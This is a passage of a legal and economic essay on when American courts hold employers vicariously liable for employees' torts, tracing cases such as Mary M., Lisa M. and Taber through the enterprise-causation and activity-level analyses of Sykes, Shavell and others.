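Ronnell Lynch sold cookies for the National Biscuit Company, which gave him his own territory in March 1969. Over the next two months, grocers complained that he was overly aggressive and took shelf space reserved for rival brands. On 1 May he and Jerome Lange, the manager of a small grocery store, argued about how Lynch was servicing the store. Lange told him to stop swearing in front of children or leave. Lynch dared him to fight, Lange refused, and Lynch beat him badly and threw merchandise around the store.

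In *Lange v. National Biscuit Company* (1973), the Minnesota Supreme Court held the company vicariously liable for its employee Lynch's assault on Lange. The jury had found that Lynch acted outside the scope of his employment but that the company was negligent in hiring and keeping him. The trial judge set aside the negligence finding, which left Lange with nothing from the company, and the Supreme Court reversed. Under the state's old rule, a court had to decide when the argument stopped being business and became personal. The justices thought this arbitrary because it assumed that a man in a rage makes a rational decision to cross "some imaginary line". They held that an employer is liable for an assault when its source is related to the employee's duties and it happens within work-related limits of time and place.

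The justices defended this rule with what they called the entrepreneur theory, which is the loss-spreading argument and has the gap that Douglas found in it. The facts supported a better defence. A company that sends pushy salesmen to compete for shelf space will have more quarrels with grocers than one that sends its cookies by post, and the complaints were evidence of this. But under the new rule a court looks for the origin of the quarrel and need not ask whether the business made violence more likely.

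*Lange* was a modest step, since Lynch had started arguing to further the company's business. The justices also named seven states that had already abandoned the motive test for assaults, relying on decisions from Mississippi in 1896 to Montana in 1947, so this line of cases was much older than *Bushey*.

California's Court of Appeal drew directly on *Bushey* in *Rodgers v. Kemper Construction Co.* (1975). Judges have often retold the facts of *Rodgers* since, including the California Supreme Court in *Lisa M. v. Henry Mayo Newhall Memorial Hospital* (1995) and the Second Circuit in *Taber v. Maine* (1995). Two employees of a subcontractor stayed on the site for several hours after their shift, drinking in a rest area called the "dry house". They then asked another contractor's employee for a ride on the bulldozer he was driving. When he refused, they attacked him and a fellow worker with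 fists, rocks and a hard hat, knocking one unconscious and permanently damaging the other's eyesight.

Nobody was doing any work for the subcontractor at that point, but the court still held it liable because it customarily let its men stay and drink, and supervisors often joined them. The attackers and victims had also been strangers until their jobs brought them together, which ruled out a private grudge. The court asked whether the conduct was "not so unusual or startling that it would seem unfair" to count the loss among the costs of the business. Like Friendly, it distinguished this kind of foreseeability from the kind used in negligence cases.

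The *Rodgers* formula became standard in California, but it combines the question of how unusual an event was with the question of whether it would "seem unfair" to hold the employer liable. Courts can check the first, at least roughly. The second is the point in dispute, and Weinstein's circularity objection applies to it in full. The formula causes little trouble when both questions favor the same result. In *Perez v. Van Groningen & Sons* (1986), for example, a farm employee let his nephew ride on a tractor, a branch knocked the boy into the machine the tractor was pulling, and the California Supreme Court held the farm liable.

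### The police officer and the ultrasound technician

At about 2:30 a.m. on 3 October 1981, Sergeant Leigh Schroyer of the Los Angeles police stopped a woman for erratic driving. He was on duty, in uniform and armed. She did badly on a sobriety test and begged him not to take her to jail. He ordered her into his car, drove her home, demanded "payment" for not arresting her, and raped her. When she screamed, he threatened her with jail. A jury awarded her $150,000 against the city.

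An appeal court overturned the award against Los Angeles for a rape by one of its police officers. The court thought the crime "so unusual, startling and uncharacteristic" that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *State Justices Asked to Find City Liable in Rape by LAPD Officer* (1991). In *Mary M. v. City of Los Angeles* (1991), the California Supreme Court used much the same wording but restored the verdict. Justice Joyce Kennard wrote that officers may detain people at gunpoint, handcuff them and order them into cars, and that it is neither startling nor unexpected that some will abuse this power. Although sexual assaults by officers were "fortunately uncommon", she considered the risk of them broadly incidental to policing.

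She supported the result with three aims of employer liability:

- Preventing a recurrence. Liability would encourage precautions, and police departments would hardly respond by disarming their officers or ceasing to enforce the law.
- Compensating victims. The legislature already let people recover from public bodies for police beatings, and a rape victim's need was as great.
- Spreading the loss among those who benefit. The community gains from police power and should bear the cost of its misuse.

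The decision left the question to the jury, which could find that this rape arose from the misuse of official authority. It did not make cities automatically liable for every assault by an officer on duty. Justice Marvin Baxter rejected this approach and agreed with the judgment only because the city itself had submitted a jury instruction that almost guaranteed it would lose. The *Los Angeles Times* (1991) reported his warning that the ruling could turn "blameless public agencies into liability insurers" for much of their officers' intentional misconduct.

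Four years later the same court declined to hold a hospital vicariously liable for a sexual assault by one of its technicians. Lisa M., who was 19 and pregnant, had gone to the emergency room after a fall. The technician, Bruce Tripoli, took her alone to a dimly lit room for an ultrasound examination. As was his practice, he refused to let her boyfriend come in. After the prescribed scans, he falsely told her that he needed to go further to learn the baby's sex, and he used that pretext to assault her. She realized only later that this was not part of the procedure.

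Justice Kathryn Werdegar, writing for the majority in *Lisa M.*, accepted that the assault would not have happened without Tripoli's job, but held that a sexual tort arises from the employment only if "its motivating emotions were fairly attributable to work-related events or conditions". Nothing in the scan had provoked Tripoli. She contrasted him with a therapist who mishandles the feelings that therapy predictably creates, and blamed the assault on "propinquity and lust", a phrase from an earlier federal case. She distinguished *Mary M.* because the hospital had given Tripoli no coercive authority over his patient.

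Schroyer would also fail the motivating-emotions test, because traffic policing no more produced his motives than ultrasound work produced Tripoli's. The majority in *Mary M.* could hold the city liable because it looked at the power Schroyer's job gave him. *Lisa M.* reaches a different result largely by looking first at why Tripoli acted. Calling police authority "unique" lets both decisions stand, but it does not explain why power should matter in one case and motive in the other.

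If the question is whether the job raised the risk, the hospital's position looks much weaker. Werdegar wrote that Tripoli took advantage of "solitude, access and superior knowledge", and the hospital had supplied all of these. Lisa M. would not have believed the same lie from a stranger in the street. The majority replied, correctly, that the question was "not one of statistical frequency", since a rare harm can still be characteristic. But a job can also make a harm much more likely while the harm stays rare. If, to use invented figures, one in a million ordinary meetings between strangers ended in an assault, and five in a million unsupervised intimate examinations did, assaults by technicians would be very rare, yet the setting would account for four-fifths of the risk.

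The distinction can be defended as one of degree. A motorist who resists an officer commits a crime, while a patient may decline a scan, so police power probably raises the risk more. But nobody offered the court evidence of how much more, and the right to decline a scan gives little protection to a patient who has been deceived about what it requires.

Werdegar also worried that hospitals might overreact by monitoring every contact between staff and patients, and she had no information on whether they could insure against such assaults or at what price. She drew no firm conclusion from either point. She agreed with the hospital that considering loss spreading was another way of asking whether the conduct was "unusual or startling", so it added nothing to the test. The remaining argument was that holding hospitals liable for assaults by anyone whose duties include intimate examination would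 "virtually" remove the limit on their liability. That overstates the effect, because a hospital would still not be liable for a technician's assault on a neighbour.

Justice Stanley Mosk dissented, arguing that a jury could find that Tripoli's impulse came from the intimate contact his work required. Kennard also dissented, accepting the majority's principle but arguing that a jury should decide how it applied, as in *Mary M.* Two justices in the majority would have overruled *Mary M.* The court sent the claim that the hospital itself had been negligent back for decision.

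*Lyon v. Carey* (1976), the source of the phrase about propinquity, makes the motive approach look even stranger. A man delivering a mattress quarrelled with the customer about how she would pay, then beat and sexually assaulted her. A federal appeals court upheld a verdict against his employer because the jury could trace the attack to the quarrel. On this reasoning, a victim's claim may depend on whether her attacker argued with her first. If the concern is the danger the work adds, the more important fact is surely that his job got him into her home.

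California has kept *Mary M.* as a narrow exception. Shortly before *Lisa M.*, the California Supreme Court held in *Farmers Insurance Group v. County of Santa Clara* (1995) that a deputy sheriff who sexually harassed his co-workers had acted outside the scope of his employment. The law firm Proskauer (2002) reports that in *Doe 1 v. City of Murrieta*, an officer abused two 16-year-old participants in a police Explorer programme. The appeal court refused to hold the city vicariously liable, and Pennington (2003) argued that it had "missed the mark". The girls were not under arrest, but the officer's position had given him access to them. According to the law firm Kronick, the state's general rule is that an employee who commits a sex crime on duty has acted outside the scope of employment.

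### Off-duty servicemen on Guam

On 13 April 1985 Robert Maine, a Navy serviceman stationed on Guam, finished a 24-hour shift and spent the rest of the day drinking on the base. He drank at a beach party, in his barracks, at the enlisted men's club and at a party in a superior officer's room, with several other superior officers present. At about 11:30 p.m. he drove out to find food, felt tired, turned back and crashed into a car on a public road, severely injuring Scott Taber, a Navy construction worker on weekend leave.

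Taber sued in a federal court in New York, so his case about Guam reached Friendly's old court. Guam had copied its statute on employer liability from California, so Calabresi looked mainly to California decisions, and he held the government liable in *Taber*. He wrote that drinking on the base was commonplace, if not officially condoned, and that running a base carries the obvious risk that a drunken serviceman will occasionally leave it and do damage. He added that the Navy's control over people on its base made it even more suitable to bear the cost. When the government argued that it had not benefited from the drinking, Calabresi answered that benefit to the employer matters only as one way of showing that a harm is a cost of its enterprise.

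Calabresi presented this as the same conclusion Friendly had reached, although Friendly had said the government would not be liable if Lane had caused an accident on the street. The two positions can be reconciled because Lane drank in a bar, whereas Maine drank on the Navy's premises, partly with his superiors. Calabresi relied on *Childers v. Shasta Livestock Auction Yard* (1987), in which a foreman gave two employees the keys to his office and told them to have a beer. Hours later one of them, drunk, drove off the road, killing herself and injuring her colleague. The California court held that an employer can be liable when an employee becomes dangerous in the course of employment and causes harm elsewhere.

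This places the limit better than Friendly's closed-off dock did, because it depends on where the employer added to the risk, and the harm may happen anywhere. But it still lacks a comparison with ordinary life. Drinking is common in many student towns too. To show that drunken crashes are characteristic of a naval base, one would want to know whether its men drive drunk more often than civilians of the same age.

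The California case *Purton v. Marriott Int'l* took the idea further (Proskauer, 2013). A hotel employee drank heavily at a staff party and got home safely. He then went out again to drive a drunken co-worker home, and killed another motorist while driving at over 100 miles an hour. The trial judge ruled for the hotel company, but the appeal court sent the case back because a jury might reasonably find the company liable.

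Courts hearing cases from Guam did not follow Calabresi. In 2005 Petty Officer Quinten McCoy, off duty since noon, was driving his own car to basketball practice at the base gym. When he opened the console, banknotes blew around the car, and he drifted into the oncoming lane and hit Richard Sharrock's car. In *Sharrock v. United States of America* (2010), the District Court of Guam dismissed the claim against the Navy. The judge treated *Taber* as a decision about drunkenness and relied on a 1974 Guam case that Calabresi had declined to follow. She feared that the plaintiffs' argument would make the government liable for virtually any tort by a serviceman, on duty or off.

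In *Sharrock v. United States* (2012), the Ninth Circuit affirmed, applying the *Rodgers* formula but finding no liability because the Navy had encouraged McCoy to play but had not required it. The court noted that it had cited *Taber* only on a separate rule about servicemen's claims, and it declined to add anything on drunk driving. The circuit has therefore neither adopted nor rejected *Taber*.

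The result in *Sharrock* fits Friendly's comparison well enough. A man who glances away from the road on his way to a ball game is an ordinary hazard, and the Navy had done little to increase it. So does a 2005 decision that the Guam judge discussed, in which the Ninth Circuit refused to hold the Navy liable for a master chief who shared a twelve-pack of beer with a friend in his car on the way to gamble in Nevada. The reasoning in *Sharrock* threatens the theory more than the outcome does. Both courts refused to be guided by workers' compensation cases, which they thought served a different policy, and so set aside the analogy Traynor had relied on.

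### States that keep the purpose test

On 11 November 1996 Oscar Gonzalez was driving a tractor-trailer through Maine for the Land Transport Corporation. He tailgated Robert Nichols's pickup and repeatedly tried to pass it where passing was forbidden. Nichols twice made an obscene gesture. At a red light Gonzalez got out, attacked Nichols with a rubber-coated metal cable and stabbed him in the thigh.

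In *Nichols v. Land Transport Corporation* (2000), Nichols argued that the dispute had grown out of Gonzalez's driving, which was his job. The First Circuit held that this was not enough to make the employer liable, because Maine follows the Restatement and so keeps the purpose test. Under the Restatement's commentary, even when a servant loses his temper over events at work, his employer is not liable if he had no intention of acting for it.

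In *Fields v. Sanders*, the California court had held the employer liable for a very similar attack, and almost the only difference between the two cases is the state's rule. The First Circuit also cited a 1979 Washington case in which a truck driver beat a motorist with a metal pipe after a similar gesture. The employer won that case too. The First Circuit listed courts in Arizona and Alaska among those keeping the purpose requirement, and courts in Florida, Arkansas, Minnesota and California among those that had dropped it.

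Some courts have broadened the purpose test without formally abandoning it. In *Weinberg v. Johnson* (1986), an employee of a laundromat in Washington, D.C., shot a customer after an argument about missing shirts. The court said it was applying the Restatement, but held that the test covered a tort arising from any dispute the employee first took up on the employer's behalf. The First Circuit called this a departure from the Restatement, and added that the broader test would not have helped Nichols, because Gonzalez had not confronted him on the company's behalf.

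The table applies Dalley's three tests to the facts of these cases. No court measured how much the job raised the risk, so the entries in that column are estimates based on the facts.

| Employee's act | Meant to serve the employer | Grew out of a work dispute | Job raised the risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynch beats the grocer | Not by the time of the blows | Yes | Yes | Employer liable |
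| Off-shift workers attack two men over a bulldozer ride | No | Yes, loosely | Yes | Employer liable |
| Schroyer rapes the motorist | No | No | Yes | Employer liable, on the jury's verdict |
| Tripoli assaults the patient | No | No | Probably | Employer not liable |
| Maine drives drunk | No | No | Probably | Employer liable |
| McCoy drives to basketball | Hardly | No | Barely | Employer not liable |
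| Gonzalez stabs the motorist | No | Yes | Probably | Employer not liable |

The column for raised risk matches every result except those for Tripoli and Gonzalez. Gonzalez's result is easy to explain because Maine does not use that test, but Tripoli's case arose in the state that has done most to develop the test.

### Rebuilding the test from ordinary tort law

After surveying American law, Geistfeld concluded in 2024 that the "motive test rules the land." His opening example is *Burton v. Chen* (2023), in which a chronic-pain patient alleged that a physician's assistant had touched her sexually without permission and threatened to withhold her medication unless she complied with his demands. Utah's Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of her claim against the assistant's employer because such acts were not of the general kind he was employed to perform.

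Another basis for employer liability has also mostly failed. A provision of the *Restatement (Second) of Agency* allowed liability where the employment relationship had "aided" the employee in committing the tort. The US Supreme Court used it in 1998 for sexual harassment claims under federal employment law, but gave employers a defence based partly on their own care. Dalley objected that true vicarious liability applies however careful the employer has been. Delaware's Supreme Court used the same idea in 2018 to hold a public employer liable for a police officer's sexual misconduct. Courts in Michigan and Iowa rejected it, and the Michigan judges objected that it had essentially no parameters. The later Restatement omits it.

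Like Schwartz, Geistfeld sees nothing in Friendly's approach to stop liability from covering every injury an enterprise causes, and he thinks courts resisted it for that reason. His alternative begins with liability that every court accepts, which arises when an overzealous employee breaks the employer's rules while trying to serve it. This liability is hard to justify under agency law, the law on how one person can act for another, because the employer never authorized the act. Geistfeld argues that it is justified because hiring people creates a foreseeable risk that some will be careless or overzealous. But hiring also creates other foreseeable risks, which can include an employee acting wholly for himself. On his account, the employer is liable for such an act if the employment relationship raised the foreseeable risk of it above the background level outside the workplace.

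In practice this comes close to Friendly's comparison with the community in general. Geistfeld keeps that comparison but justifies it by the ordinary tort rule that liability extends to harms within the risk that made the conduct wrongful. Because the employer is then liable only for tortious risks, his account explains why the employee must have committed a tort, which Friendly's sentiment could not. He also settles part of the baseline problem by using the world outside the workplace as the point of comparison.

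Judges in ordinary tort cases also disagree about how broadly to describe a risk, and a court could still call Tripoli's act either "a sexual assault by a technician" or "an abuse of trust in an examination room". Someone who favours the purpose test can also accept liability for the overzealous employee on a different ground, that he was still trying to do the employer's business. Neither Geistfeld's argument from consistency nor Friendly's comparison between Lane and the boatswain would persuade that person.

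His version would change results, which may explain why judges would hesitate to adopt it. The physician's assistant in *Burton* allegedly used his control over pain medication much as Schroyer used the threat of jail, and a patient outside the clinic would not have faced that pressure from him. Tripoli's hospital would probably be liable as well. Werdegar refused to accept that consequence in 1995, and a court that shares her concern about hospitals will ask how such liability would affect the price and quality of care before it asks how much the risk rose.

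## The economic case for charging losses to the enterprise, 1980–2018

Werdegar's worry about hospitals and Friendly's doubt about charging the Coast Guard were both economic. From about 1980, a handful of American lawyers and economists worked out when charging employers for losses changes what they do, and how large the charge should be. They considered one rule more efficient than another if the people who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay.

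### Why the employment contract does not settle the matter

Coase's argument about bargaining, which Friendly thought unrealistic for shipyards, looks stronger between an employer and an employee, because they already have a contract. Suppose the parcel driver can pay any damages a court awards, and her careless accidents cost strangers an average of $5 a trip. If the law makes only her liable, she will want $5 a trip more in wages than if the company paid the damages. A trip therefore costs the company the same whichever of them is liable, so it runs the same number of trips, and the two can split the risk as they like.

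In 1982 the law professor Lewis Kornhauser examined when this argument fails, as did Sykes (1984) in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*. Sykes (1988), in *The Boundaries of Vicarious Liability*, reduced the conditions to two. The argument fails if the employee cannot pay in full, because the victim then collects more when the employer is liable too, leaving the employer and employee a larger loss to divide. It also fails if an agreement about the risk is expensive to write and enforce. Both conditions are common. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, a survey of this literature, reports that Kornhauser, Sykes and the economist Steven Shavell agreed on the main result, that employer liability is more likely to be worthwhile the further the possible damages exceed the employee's assets.

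Lawyers call a person judgment-proof if she is too poor to pay the damages a court would award. Sykes uses an example to explain why such an employee will not get her employer's protection against liability. She owns $10,000 and runs a one-in-ten risk of a $1 million judgment that no amount of care can reduce. To protect her savings, the employer has to promise the whole million, because the first $990,000 would go to the victim and leave her savings still exposed. That promise costs an average of $100,000, and she would never give up so much in wages to protect $10,000. The risk therefore stays with her, although the employer could bear it more easily. Sykes adds that an employer may seek out workers with nothing to lose for its dangerous jobs.

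Sykes explained in 1984 why an employer can usually bear risk better than its workers can. An employer has many workers, so its losses average out. Its shareholders tend to own small stakes in many companies, and one insurance policy for a whole workforce costs less to run than a policy for each worker. This is a more exact version of the old loss-spreading argument, and it has the same weakness, because it would apply just as well to the cousin at the wedding.

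The argument so far concerns harm to strangers. A customer who knew how often a firm's workers hurt people, and that the workers could not pay damages, would pay the firm less for its services, so the firm would bear the cost even without liability. A customer who doesn't know the risk is in the same position as a stranger. Few hospital patients know how often technicians assault people during scans, so market prices would not have made the hospital bear the cost of the assault on Lisa M.

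### One delivery trip

Suppose a delivery trip earns the company $3 after wages, fuel and the van, but before any accident costs. On one trip in a thousand, the driver carelessly injures someone, at a cost of $5,000. Injuries therefore cost an average of $5 a trip, and the average trip leaves society $2 worse off. The driver owns $500. If she alone is liable, she risks an average of 50 cents a trip, so she will ask for at most 50 cents more in wages. Now suppose that for $1 a trip the company can buy a precaution, such as a less hurried schedule, which cuts the chance of an accident from one in a thousand to one in five thousand.

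| Who is liable, and what the company does | Company's profit per trip | Gain to society per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Driver alone, no precaution | $2.50 | −$2.00 |
| Driver alone, precaution | $1.90 | $1.00 |
| Company too, no precaution | −$2.00 | −$2.00 |
| Company too, precaution | $1.00 | $1.00 |

If the driver alone is liable, the company makes more money without the precaution, so it does not buy it and runs trips that do more harm than good. Making the company liable internalizes the loss. Its profit then equals the gain to society in both rows, and it buys the precaution because the trip is profitable only with it. If there were no precaution to buy, the company would stop running these trips and keep only those that earned more than $5.

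Shavell pointed out in 1980 that a negligence rule can lead people to take proper care but gives them no reason to consider how much of an activity to carry on, which economists call the activity level. If a court held the employer liable only for negligence, rather than strictly liable, the company would be negligent here if it failed to spend $1 to prevent $4 of injury. It would therefore buy the precaution and owe nothing for the accidents that still happened. A less valuable trip that earns $1.50 would then leave the company 50 cents after the precaution, so the company would run it. But the remaining accidents cost strangers an average of $1, so society would lose 50 cents on the trip.

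Strict liability has the reverse defect. Victims who know they will be fully compensated have no reason to do less of what exposes them to harm, and no ordinary liability rule can make both sides bear the same loss. Sykes thought this mattered little on the roads, because a large business that pays for accidents every year will take them into account when it decides how much driving to do, whereas hardly anyone considers who would be liable for a collision when deciding whether to go for a walk. The defect matters more when the victim is another business, such as Bushey, which could fit locks or charge more for overhauls.

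Kraakman reports two further limits to the activity-level argument. First, it works properly only if the employee is also strictly liable. Otherwise the price leaves out the cost of careful drivers' accidents, as it did in Calabresi's account. In 1993 A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell proposed closing this gap by making firms strictly liable for the harm their operations cause, while employees remained liable only for negligence. The second limit concerns public bodies. Larry Kramer and Sykes pointed out in 1987 that a city does not set its output by profit, so charging it for torts might leave it doing too much or too little, and nobody can say which. They thought a negligence rule might suit cities better. In *Mary M.*, Kennard counted on the police not to enforce the law any less because they had to pay for its abuse. If she was right, the case for charging Los Angeles rests entirely on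 what the city could do to control its officers.

### What an employer can do about its workers

The simplest way for an employer to control workers is to watch them. If it can cheaply see whether they have put a barricade around an excavation, it need only order one and check. When it cannot see the work, it can make pay, promotion and continued employment depend on a clean record. Sykes notes that this may deter a worker more than a lawsuit would, because a court can take only what she owns now, while losing her career would also cost her future earnings.

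Neither method works well on a worker whom the employer cannot observe and who does not plan to stay. The employer can threaten to recover from her whatever it pays the victim, but the limited evidence Sykes found suggested that employers rarely do so. Employer liability can then make matters worse. A victim who could sue only the driver might pursue the driver's last $500, but nobody will bother when the company is also liable. The employer could tie the worker's pay to accidents, but a worker who dislikes risk will want a higher wage in return, and the scheme may cost more than it saves.

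Shavell added reasons to think that firms can usually do better than courts. A firm tends to know more than its workers about the dangers of the work, and it can rearrange the work. It may also judge its workers' conduct more accurately than a court would, and it can act even when nobody outside the firm can tell who made the mistake. Arlen and MacLeod, in *Torts, Expertise, and Authority*, cite a study of medical errors in which investigators could name a single person responsible in only about 38 per cent of cases. In the other cases, an injured patient would struggle to sue anyone but the hospital.

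Monitoring workers also produces evidence of their carelessness, however, and Jennifer Arlen showed in 1994 that liability can therefore discourage employers from monitoring. Suppose the parcel company's victims can prove the driver's carelessness only half the time, so the company pays an average of $2.50 a trip. A free camera in the van would cut accidents by 40 per cent, but it would also prove carelessness in every remaining accident, raising the company's average payment to $3. The company would leave the camera out, even though it would prevent an average of $2 of injury a trip. C.Y. Cyrus Chu and Yingyi Qian found a similar effect in civil cases, where an employer has reason to hide what it knows about a worker's negligence. One remedy is a negligence rule, which holds an employer liable for failing to monitor. Arlen and Kraakman suggested others in 1997, including strict liability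 with damages reduced by a court to offset the added exposure from monitoring.

Sharkey, in *Institutional Liability for Employees’ Intentional Torts* (2018), starts from the difficulty of proving an employer's own negligence. The victim must show that the employer's hiring checks or supervision failed, and such failures are hard to detect from outside. Employers who expect to escape liability some of the time will take too little care. Strict liability avoids this problem because the victim need not prove anything about the employer's precautions. Arlen's problem and Sharkey's therefore favour different rules, and which is worse probably depends on the work. It is easy to detect that a company has declined to install cameras, but much harder to detect that a church or a residential school, the kind of institution Sharkey has in mind, has ignored rumours about a member of staff.

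### How much of the loss belongs to the business

The delivery example assumed that the injury was a cost of delivering parcels. The scope of employment exists because some injuries are not costs of the employer's business. Sykes's 1988 article distinguished the two kinds of injury by enterprise causation, the extent to which the existence of the business raises the probability of a wrong. By a wrong he meant an injurious act that leads to liability of a given size. A business fully causes a wrong if closing it, and leaving the employee without work, would reduce the probability of that wrong to zero, and partially causes it if the probability would fall but not to zero.

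His example is a service station attendant. If the attendant repairs a customer's car badly, the station fully causes any resulting accident, because he would not be repairing customers' cars without the job. If he beats his wife, and would do so just as often without the job, the station does not cause the violence. If the stress of the job makes the violence more frequent, the station is a partial cause.

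The comparison is with unemployment, even though a real attendant would probably find work at another station. Sykes defends this choice with an example of two department stores, Sears and Wards. A man has a 0.1 chance of doing $10,000 of harm if he is out of work and a 0.2 chance if he works at either store, so hiring him adds $1,000 of expected harm. A court that compared Sears with Wards would find no difference and charge neither, and both stores would hire too many people. The benchmark therefore has to be a situation in which no business uses the worker's time.

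Suppose that in the delivery example the company can't buy any precaution, and that without the job the driver would have spent the same hour driving on errands of her own, with a 0.0008 chance of the same $5,000 injury. The risk on the delivery trip is still 0.001, so the company's activity adds only 0.0002 to the risk and $1 to the expected loss. The trip earns $3, so it is worth $2 to society after subtracting the added harm. If a court charges the company for every injury its driver causes, the trip costs the company $5 in expected liability, it stops running the trip, and society loses that $2. If the company pays nothing, it runs this trip, as it should, but it also runs trips that earn 50 cents and do $1 of additional harm.

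The efficient charge is the added harm and no more. Sykes puts this as a principle: the judgment should leave the business bearing an expected cost equal to the increase in expected loss that it brings about. As a share of damages, that is the added probability divided by the total probability, here 0.0002 divided by 0.001, or one-fifth. The company would pay $1,000 after each accident, which averages $1 a trip. (A small part of this would reach it through wages anyway, and an exact court would subtract that.)

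Courts do not ordinarily award a fifth of the damages against an employer. Sykes concludes only that, if courts must charge the employer with everything or nothing, full liability is more likely to be the better choice the more the business adds to the expected loss. The example gives a cut-off if trips of every value are equally common and the driver has no money. Full liability then wrongly stops trips worth between $1 and $5, while no liability wrongly permits trips worth between nothing and $1. The waste from full liability is sixteen times as large. The two errors waste the same amount when the business adds half the expected loss, and full liability is better when it adds more. A different distribution of trip values would change the cut-off.

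Proportional damages weaken the incentive to take care. Suppose the $1 precaution is available again, cutting the chance of an accident from 0.001 to 0.0002 and preventing $4 of expected injury. A company that pays $1,000 per accident will not buy the precaution, because doing so reduces its expected damages by only 80 cents. Under full damages the reduction would be $4, and the company would buy it. When the driver would have been a danger anyway, therefore, no single level of damages can lead companies both to make worthwhile trips and to make them safely.

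For wrongs that a business does little to cause but could cheaply prevent, Sykes prefers what he calls vicarious liability based on negligence. The employer pays in full if it failed to take a sensible precaution and pays nothing if it took it. On these figures the company buys the precaution and keeps $2. Its driver is then less dangerous on the job than she would have been off it, so there is no added harm to charge for. Sykes noticed that some people do more damage out of work than in it. An employer who keeps them busy provides a benefit it is not fully paid for, and he thought this might in some cases be a reason against employer liability.

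### Detours, assaults and the drydock again

By this measure, the old law of frolic and detour seems to have used the wrong tests. Courts often asked how far the driver had strayed, and some asked whether the employer could have foreseen it, as Young B. Smith's zone of risk would suggest. Sykes objects to both. If a driver stops for groceries that she would otherwise have driven out to buy on Saturday, she adds no danger to the roads, however short and predictable the stop. If a salesman sent across the country drives a hundred miles out of his way to see a canyon, his employer has caused the added risk, because he would not have been there without the job. Under Sykes's rule, the employer pays if the errand probably would not have happened without the employment, or if the employment substantially raised the chance of an accident in another way, such as by sending the driver into a strange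 city.

Sykes adds, as Smith had not, that an employer who must pay for accidents on short errands may forbid them, and its drivers will then make separate trips from home, increasing total driving. His rule is hard to apply because only the driver knows whether she would have gone to the tobacconist by car on her day off, and she has a reason to give the answer that suits her, whereas a court can measure the length of a detour on a map. Sharkey records that the federal appeals court in Chicago nevertheless quoted the rule in a 1988 railroad case.

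For deliberate wrongs, enterprise causation makes the employee's motive much less important. An act meant to serve the employer would rarely have happened without the employer, so the purpose test rarely charges a business with a wrong it did not cause. But the test misses wrongs that the job made likely and the employee committed for himself. Sykes approved of the result in *Lyon v. Carey* because the employee's "badge of employment" got him through the customer's door. On Sykes's reasoning, the quarrel over payment, on which the court also relied, would not matter. Enterprise causation also supports liability in Tripoli's case. If the hospital's work accounts for most of the risk, as in the invented figures given earlier, charging the hospital for the full loss would be closer to the efficient amount than charging it nothing.

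In *Bushey*, Sykes's definition gives a judge less room than Friendly's test did to describe the harm loosely. Sykes defines a wrong by the size of the liability, because he wants to measure how much the business adds to the total. A drunk without a ship can break a window or start a fight, but he will very seldom have the chance to sink a drydock that its owner values at $750,000, so nearly all of a loss that size was attributable to the Coast Guard. If the sailor had instead set fire to a bar, as in Friendly's hypothetical, the government would have been a partial cause at most. *Gordon*, in which the soldier had army grenades, falls on the same side as *Bushey*.

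Besides causation, Sykes sets a second condition for holding the employer liable for a personally motivated assault, which is that liability must not weaken the employee's own reasons to behave. An employee who expects his employer to pay for a deliberate wrong has less reason to hold back. Polinsky and Shavell answered that the employer's sanctions may be too weak anyway, because the worst a firm can usually do is dismiss him. They argued that the state should therefore punish the employee through the criminal law and leave the firm to pay damages. The criminal law already punishes employees for rape and assault.

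Sykes supports, with one change, an existing rule for cases where a business could stop a wrong it did nothing to cause. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an employer must take reasonable care to control an employee even outside the scope of employment, if it knows that it can and should, and if the employee is on its premises or using its property. Sykes would drop the requirement about premises or property. He imagines an officer drinking in the same bar as a drunken enlisted man. The officer could restrain him with a word, but the government would owe nothing under the existing rule because they are in a bar and not on a ship.

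Judges have adopted little of this economic reasoning. Like Geistfeld, Sharkey found the purpose test still dominant for deliberate wrongs, and she treats *Bushey* and *Taber* as exceptions. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) expressly rejects tests based on whether the employment made the tort more likely. It limits liability to work under the employer's control for economic reasons, arguing that wider liability would give the employer no incentive to prevent harm and that the employer could not insure against risks it cannot estimate. The incentive argument overlooks the activity level, because a business that cannot make a dangerous job safer can still do less of it.

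### Hiring contractors instead

A firm is ordinarily not liable for the torts of an independent contractor, someone whose manner of working it has no right to control. Arlen and Macleod (2005) argue in *Beyond master-servant* that this rule undermines the incentives the economists had praised. A firm can avoid liability by giving up control, so it will do so even where control is the best way to prevent harm. It also benefits from choosing contractors who cannot pay damages.

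The delivery company has a strong incentive to use a contractor. It earns $1 a trip when it employs the driver and takes the precaution. It earns $2.50 if it gives the route to a contractor whose only assets are a van and $500, and avoids telling him how to drive, because he will add only 50 cents to his price to cover his own risk. The trip that was worth $1 to society now costs it $2. The company has responded rationally to the law, but the victims are no better off than they would be without employer liability.

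Arlen and MacLeod's fuller model is about American health insurers. Managed care organizations, which review a doctor's proposed treatment and may refuse to pay for it, usually hire doctors as contractors and so avoid liability for their negligence. By 1997 only about 2 per cent of American health plans still left treatment wholly to the doctor and simply paid the bill. In the model, doctors choose how much to invest in keeping up their skills, and the insurer chooses how often to overrule them. Neither choice can be written into an enforceable contract, because terms such as "medically necessary" are too vague. If doctors can pay any judgment, and the two sides can agree on penalties for each other's negligence, it makes no difference whether the law holds the doctor or the insurer liable. If doctors cannot pay in full, holding the insurer liable is strictly better, even when the doctors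 are contractors.

This argument is an objection to the boundary of employer liability and, if anything, a reason to extend it to harm done by contractors. But the extension cannot cover everyone who pays for work. A railway passenger hires the railway in a loose sense, and Sykes used that example in 1984 to show that the party doing the work is sometimes better able to bear the risk. Outside large firms and their employees, Shavell saw no natural reason to presume that the party giving the orders is richer or can see what the other is doing. Under a rule based on wealth and control, courts would have to establish who has each, which would make trials longer than asking who is on the payroll.

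Some evidence suggests that firms escape liability less than the theory predicts. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, notes that scholars had long expected rising liability to push dangerous work out to contractors with few assets. In his simple model, contractors with nothing to lose take poor care and cause more accidents, and the resulting liability can exceed what the hiring firm saved. He applied the model to oil companies after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill of 1989 had raised their exposure, and found that contracting out decreased. This evidence covers one industry after one enormous accident, and an oil company can hardly expect to avoid blame for a contractor's spill. A parcel company has less to fear from hiring careless contractors, because its accidents are small and scattered.

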